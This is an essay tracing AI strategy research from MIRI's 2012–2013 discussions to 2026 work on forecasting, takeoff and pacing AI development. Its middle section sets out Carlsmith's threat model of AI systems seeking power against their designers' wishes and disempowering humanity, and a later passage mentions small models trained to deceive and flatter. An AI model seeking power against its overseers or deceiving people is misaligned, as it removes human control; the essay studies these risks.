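Around early September, Muehlhauser had already defended the new policy in the comments on an older LessWrong post, *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*. Wei Dai could not understand why MIRI was pushing hard to popularise Friendly AI research but making "almost no efforts to make people more interested in strategy". He suggested that MIRI could hold workshops on strategy, post more about it on LessWrong, or at least join in more enthusiastically when others did.

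Wei Dai also thought the technical work might do harm. People who came to work on a problem in Friendly AI might find it absorbing and carry on even when the results helped to build AI in general. Their published papers would draw in others with no interest in safety. Wei Dai asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later concluded that the work was too dangerous. Muehlhauser passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss this in person, as Wei Dai was about to visit.

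Muehlhauser was firmer on the charge of neglect. He pointed out that he had begun *AI Risk and Opportunity*, that he interviewed experts mostly about strategy, that MIRI had paid Shulman's salary for years, and that most of its publications were about strategy. These are good answers to the charge of "almost no efforts", but they mostly describe work by MIRI's own people, and Wei Dai wanted MIRI to recruit others. Muehlhauser had explained the year before why he hesitated to do that. He thought a mathematician could prove useful fairly quickly by commenting on a written problem, but a potential strategist would have to read 500 pages and talk regularly with the staff for months before MIRI could tell whether they were able to do the work. He expected a call for strategists to bring in a flood of people who had thought about the subject for a month.

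Wei Dai asked what strategic information the technical work had produced. Muehlhauser replied, "Very little so far; we haven't been doing this for long." He also thought new strategic insights now took a lot of work to find, because Bostrom, Yudkowsky and a few others had found most of the easy ones over the previous fifteen years. He thought even Bostrom's book, which had taken several years, might contain nothing new to insiders.

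Wei Dai found it crazy that so much of this remained unwritten. "You're preaching to the choir", answered Muehlhauser, who had tried many times to get it written down. Paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster. Paying other people to interview them and write up the notes had mostly failed unless Muehlhauser did the writing himself, and he had little time for that. This explains why the insiders' knowledge stayed private, but Wei Dai's proposal did not require that knowledge, since outsiders only needed to catch up with what was public. Another participant agreed that it would help even if outsiders rediscovered only a small part of what the insiders knew, because more people could then check it. Muehlhauser said he did not want to discourage the outsiders.

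He also offered to try lowering his standards. A quick sketch takes much less time than a careful, well-referenced analysis, and is often enough to start a useful debate. He promised to post some "quick and dirty" thoughts on one strategic question within days.

### The last post

The result, on 27 September 2013, was the sixth and last instalment of the series. Muehlhauser supposed that within a couple of centuries the world would probably settle into one of four stable outcomes:

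- Friendly AI;
- unfriendly AI;
- extinction from some other cause;
- a world government powerful enough to prevent anyone from developing AI as capable as people.

He had used the probability tree to ask which event would come first. Here, without assigning probabilities, he asked what the final outcome would be. This change made brain emulation a possible means of reaching an outcome rather than an outcome itself.

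Muehlhauser listed several ways to pursue the Friendly outcome. People could work on the technical problems directly, do strategy research, or speed up intelligence amplification (making people more intelligent by biological or technical means). They could also try to achieve accurate brain emulation before AI without producing neuromorphic AI in the process, improve political and scientific institutions, or build up the communities of people concerned with these risks. He ended the list with "Other stuff" and promised more in later posts. He then gave five considerations about amplification and his opinion of each.

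| Consideration | Muehlhauser's opinion |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI may need a large team with IQs of 200 or more, while people at 130–170 could build an unfriendly one with a few more decades, much computing power, and trial and error | Doubtful. People at 130–170 could probably work out Friendly AI in 50–150 years, given the right problems and no race |
| Friendly AI researchers could gain ground if they kept the technology to themselves | Very hard, unless the technique had a drawback, such as a 10% chance of cancer, that only the most committed would accept |
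| Widespread use would speed up economic growth and science | Dominant, and probably bad |
| Amplification might make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them noticed the danger | Not convinced that this would help much |
| AI development might come to depend more on the designers' understanding, and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge | Probably true, but too small an effect to change the outcome |

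He leaned towards thinking that a world with slower growth had a better chance of Friendly AI, though he disliked the conclusion. He recalled reading "with glee" recent news about the economist Lawrence Summers, presumably that Summers had withdrawn as a candidate to head the Federal Reserve, and then remembering that the news was bad according to his own model. One reader had gone through a similar stage around the 2012 election, which strongly affected their vote, but after another year's thought had no idea whether growth was good or bad for the far future.

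In his answer to the first consideration, Muehlhauser assumed away much of the difficulty. He thought ordinary clever people could solve Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they were not in a race with the easier problem of unfriendly AI, but he believed they were in one. One commenter, who expected human-level AI within about a decade given enough resources, pointed out that on Muehlhauser's estimate MIRI was on entirely the wrong track. Another thought it more useful to ask how often a team would wrongly believe it had succeeded. More intelligent researchers might make that mistake less often even if ordinary ones could solve the problem, which is a better argument for amplification than any of the five.

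Much of the discussion was about a side claim, that atheism increases with IQ above 140. Muehlhauser had mentioned it as a "good sign" to the contrary while explaining why he doubted that rationality keeps rising with IQ. A reader followed the link and could not find the claim in the study, which showed only that the most eminent scientists were more often atheists than other scientists. Muehlhauser had other reasons to think that the eminent scientists also had higher IQs. The reader told him to edit the post.

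Muehlhauser replied that the analysis had originally opened with a long passage warning readers that it was quick and rough, which he had cut after feedback. Explaining all his reasons for the claim and tracking down the sources would have taken many hours, so he had linked to the evidence he had at hand. The complaint was about one of the few claims for which he had given any evidence. The reader was still right, because the link did not support the sentence, but checking every such remark was the work Muehlhauser had been trying to avoid. In the earlier thread, he reported that "the experiment seems to have failed", although one participant had found the post useful.

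According to MIRI's review of 2013, a short analysis post typically took 5 to 25 hours of work, and an in-depth one 10 to 60. Covering the twenty-five questions properly, with one in-depth post each, would have taken 250 to 1,500 hours, and few of the posts would have settled anything. Muehlhauser wrote in the review that it might take "10 PhD theses worth of work" to get a 2:1 update about one strategically important variable. A 2:1 update requires evidence that is twice as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false, which is enough to raise a probability from 50% to 67%, or from 20% to 33%.

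Muehlhauser still thought the stakes justified the effort, but no longer thought MIRI should carry out large strategy projects itself. Instead, MIRI would write up what insiders already knew, which he now considered a better use of its resources than new strategic research, and describe open questions for others to study. Few professors were asking for such questions, but many graduate students were, and he planned to publish short project descriptions for them once Bostrom's book was out.

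## How later research took up the method and the questions, 2013 to 2026

The project descriptions for students did appear, at least in part. In *Project guide*, Katja Grace and Muehlhauser proposed a study of the concrete ways in which an AI that outperformed people in every intellectual job could gain influence over the world. They suggested methods, places to publish, and what the researcher should already know, which the twenty-five questions had left out. In 2014 Muehlhauser also published a list of studies that could "illuminate our strategic situation with regard to superintelligence". *List of multipolar research projects*, which the forecasting group AI Impacts compiled at a January 2015 workshop on futures with several powerful AI systems instead of one, mentions Muehlhauser's list.

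The 2012 questions had less visible influence. Aird (2020), in *A central directory for open research questions*, collected dozens of such lists for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Beside the 2014 list, Michael Aird noted that Muehlhauser "also made a list in 2012". Muehlhauser later suggested an addition to the directory. In December 2021, Aird did not know for certain of anyone who had picked a project from the directory and finished it. One commenter had offered a list of projects that nobody took up, and thought it was hard to work alone on someone else's problem. Aird turned to mentoring and training researchers instead. Muehlhauser had met much the same response in 2012, so the lack of a good list was probably not the main obstacle.

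### Muehlhauser's later work

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that keeps a May 2016 copy of lukeprog's timeline. He was then studying past predictions about AI, and the source list of Muehlhauser (2016) includes a 2012 work that appears to be the timeline.

Muehlhauser wanted to know whether AI forecasters had been too optimistic so often that current forecasts needed correcting. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers had exaggerated some of it. I. J. Good, the most far-sighted author in the timeline, was no better than others at predicting dates. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years.

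The study also partly answers Dmytry's complaint that the timeline had left out the sceptics. Muehlhauser quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened. Muehlhauser also thought that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been largely right in 1965 about the limits of the AI methods of the time. Shannon's remark is brief and Dreyfus was writing about capabilities, so neither fully answers Good. But informed doubt had appeared in print, and the timeline would have been fairer if it had included it.

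Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2017) bears on question 8, which was whether Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government over molecular nanotechnology held lessons for people working on AI risk. Drexler proposed tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. When the government expanded its nanotechnology programme in 2003, it largely excluded him and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Muehlhauser suggested that Drexler's supporters had courted a popular audience before doing much technical work and had been dismissive of chemists, who then worked to keep them out. He was very unsure how much this mattered, because the machines may not be feasible.

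The founders of bioethics did much better. Doctors had neglected medical ethics, so theologians and philosophers took it up, with perhaps $10–20 million from philanthropists and other early funders between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. When government commissions and courts needed experts, the bioethicists were ready. Muehlhauser had chosen his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk. If the comparison holds, it supports doing solid work early and waiting for a chance to use it. MIRI had decided on a similar approach in 2013 for other reasons.

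In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser still saw a lack of strategic clarity as a serious bottleneck, because it was unclear which intermediate goals would make a good outcome more likely. In 2012 he could not find the money to hire one researcher to continue his series. He now leads grants on AI governance and international policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to its page *Luke Muehlhauser*.

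### Bostrom's book and Carlsmith's six steps

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the connected, book-length analysis that the series never became. Muehlhauser had given a 75% chance that the book would appear between October 2013 and April 2014. It came out in July 2014, within the wider interval he gave later.

Bostrom's book covers takeoff, arms races, oracles and the order in which technologies should arrive. He points out that a world that develops brain emulation before AI has to survive two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to AI. In the example of the private push, this is a reason to lower *q*, the chance that Friendly AI follows emulation. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* singles out the book for its detailed arguments, which newcomers no longer had to get from conversations with insiders. But Bostrom put few probabilities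 on these arguments.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He multiplied the probabilities of six steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. *AI Probability Trees*, a later summary of his report, includes these figures:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would allow it to do | .65 | .65 |
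| They have strong incentives to build it | .80 | .52 |
| Building systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | .40 | .21 |
| Some systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | .65 | .14 |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | .40 | .054 |
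| This is an existential catastrophe | .95 | .051 |

The result, about 5%, is the probability of following one path through a tree of possible outcomes to its end. Events could diverge from that path at any step, most likely because nobody can build such AI by 2070 (35%) or because safe systems turn out not to be much harder to build (31%).

Carlsmith defined his terms and explained his numbers, which Muehlhauser had not done for his illustrative tree. For example, he gave a 35% chance that the damage would stay below $1 trillion, partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings and partly because companies have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes. A reader who disagrees can therefore say which definition or number they dispute. But the numbers are still personal judgements, and small changes to several of them change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points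 to each of the first five steps raises it to 12%, while subtracting ten lowers it to just under 2%. In 2022 Carlsmith revised his own estimate to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky has argued that this kind of calculation tends to come out too low, because people who divide an event into many steps are reluctant to put any of them close to 100% and forget routes to the same outcome that skip a step. He calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%, and six at 95% to 74%, but few people could say whether a step deserves 90% or 95%. Carlsmith thought he would add a percentage point or two for the routes that skip a step, and admitted that the adjustment was unprincipled.

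The multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The bias comes from how people choose the numbers, and it can work in either direction. Someone who listed six things that must all go right for humanity to survive would probably end up too pessimistic, so it seems worth doing the calculation both ways. The probabilities of Muehlhauser's five first events had to add up to 1, which makes this mistake less likely, but to achieve this he put very different futures in the same category.

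### Networks and scenarios

In the project Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), Sam Clarke and colleagues built a network, which can include routes that a chain of steps leaves out. As Convergence Analysis explains, it has 26 main variables that affect the chance of catastrophe directly or through one another, each with a smaller model of its own. Muehlhauser had recommended this sort of influence diagram for larger problems. The project also used Analytica, the software behind his example of a climate model, but Analytica is designed for such diagrams, so its use is no evidence that the team took the idea from him.

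With a network, an analyst can treat an intervention as a change to one variable and trace its effect on the final risk. But the probabilities are still made up, and the network's structure may also be wrong. Convergence Analysis considers the approach fragile because people have to do a lot of work correctly before they can use it, and because a simple diagram of causes is unlikely to capture events this complex.

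In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis from Bayreuth, Valentin Meyer (2025) tried to use language models to reduce the work. The software extracts the structure of a written argument, then adds probabilities and turns the result into a network. Meyer tried it on Carlsmith's report and compared the result with MTAIR's version. This would have been of little use in 2012, because so few of the arguments were in writing. Many more are now, but the software cannot make an author's guesses more accurate, and Meyer discusses false precision as an objection.

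Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning partly because forecasters have so often failed to agree. In one tournament, AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records debated existential risk for months and had incentives to persuade each other, but their estimates did not converge.

Scenarios can also bring out combinations that people miss when they consider one variable at a time. Someone might prefer advanced AI in twenty years to advanced AI in five, and might prefer that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its designers intend) be easy rather than hard. But if alignment is easy, advanced AI in five years might be better, because people would get the benefits sooner.

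The number of scenarios soon becomes a problem, as it did with the tree. Kyle Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables, which gave about 15 million combinations. They reduced these to four scenarios by morphological analysis, the method Muehlhauser had passed over in 2012. To do this, they surveyed experts on how each variable was likely to turn out. Scenarios were adopted because forecasts were unreliable, but these four are only as predictive as the forecasts behind them.

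### Two later lists of questions

AI Impacts (2020) mainly kept the forecasting questions, such as when human-level AI will arrive, how abruptly, at what cost, and with how much warning. Only one of its headings concerns the effects of present choices. Brain emulation, which was prominent in 2012, appears only as an example in brackets.

*Crucial questions for longtermists* (2020), which Aird compiled for Convergence Analysis, covers AI alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. Aird focused on questions whose answers could change what people do, and broke them into smaller ones. Readers can therefore see why a question matters, which was hard to tell from Muehlhauser's numbered list of 2012. One question is whether work on AI risk might speed up AI, as Wei Dai had feared. Another is whether people will deal with safety adequately without special effort; Muehlhauser had assumed in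 his list that they would not.

Neither list includes the 2012 questions about how to ensure that a Friendly AI team is altruistic or how much it should spend on security. Those questions mattered if a small group of idealists was going to build the first superhuman AI. By 2020 that prospect had become hard to believe because large companies were so far ahead.

### Forecasting and takeoff

Soon after he changed jobs, Muehlhauser returned to question 1, how to predict technological development. His *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), written for Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence. His 2016 study includes a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, of whom 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. The second group was right, but it is hard to say whether they knew something or were just cautious. Open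 Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* was an attempt to learn from old forecasts more generally, but it had little success, partly because many of the forecasts were too vague to check.

Since then, researchers have become much better at measuring progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and found that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. If that pace continued for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

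Strategists in 2012 had nothing like this to check their forecasts against. It still falls far short of giving a date for superhuman AI, because someone has to decide what task length would be enough, and much research has no answer that a tester can check.

Questions 12 and 20 concern the economics of self-improvement and the speed of takeoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. If each improvement helps enough with finding the next, progress accelerates. If improvements become harder to find faster than the AI becomes better at finding them, progress slows down. Yudkowsky thought the evolution of the human brain suggested high returns, but he had no good measurements from AI research.

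Forethought, a research group in Oxford, made the question more precise in 2025. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a quantity *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. In this simple model,

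time for the next doubling of research effort = 2^(1 − *r*) × time for the last one

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer.

In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden put *r* between .4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These estimates are much clearer than anything available in 2012, though the range for *r* includes both acceleration and slowdown. The model also leaves out experiments. If researchers need scarce computing power to test their ideas, cleverer software may not speed them up as much as the model predicts. Muehlhauser made this point about slow experiments in question 20.

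### What people can leave to AI

Question 11 concerned which problems people must solve themselves. Karnofsky had argued in 2013 that people should leave many of the hardest problems until they had better AI tools. *Which questions can't we punt?* applies similar reasoning to strategy. Its authors expect AI to multiply the world's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, though they would not be surprised by anything from eighteen months to fifteen years. Until then, they argue, people should focus on decisions that cannot wait and by default postpone subjects such as the division of space or legal systems for superintelligent agents. They make exceptions for early choices that will be hard to reverse and for theories that may take a long time to develop.

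For this to work, AI has to become good at strategy before the decisions have to be made, and so far it has advanced unevenly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable faults in small models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that people can already hand over some safety research to AI.

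But the agents could measure whether they were succeeding, which strategists usually can't do. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, with two scoring near chance and one below it.

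For now, people still have to choose the problems and define them well enough for an AI to measure its progress. Yudkowsky's worry that powerful tools might come too late or be unsafe still applies to the hardest problems.

### Races and buying time

Question 4 was how to reduce the risk of an arms race, and question 19 was how hard it would be to stabilise the world while people worked on Friendly AI slowly. In 2012, a few people discussed these questions on a blog. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

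Amodei, one of the critics who met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in 2013, now runs Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he delayed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

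Unlike one company's restraint, a law would help with the race, because competitors would have to wait too. But it would bind only those within its jurisdiction, which is why the employees asked for an international effort. The wait would also be short. On METR's figures, 60 to 90 days is less time than the time horizon takes to double, and Muehlhauser had thought Friendly AI might take people 50 to 150 years. AI researchers may shorten that greatly, but the wait is mainly useful for testing each model before relying on it.

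Critics have attacked the plans from opposite sides. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposed law "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought Anthropic's voluntary delay achieved very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), it estimated that six weeks without training the next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.
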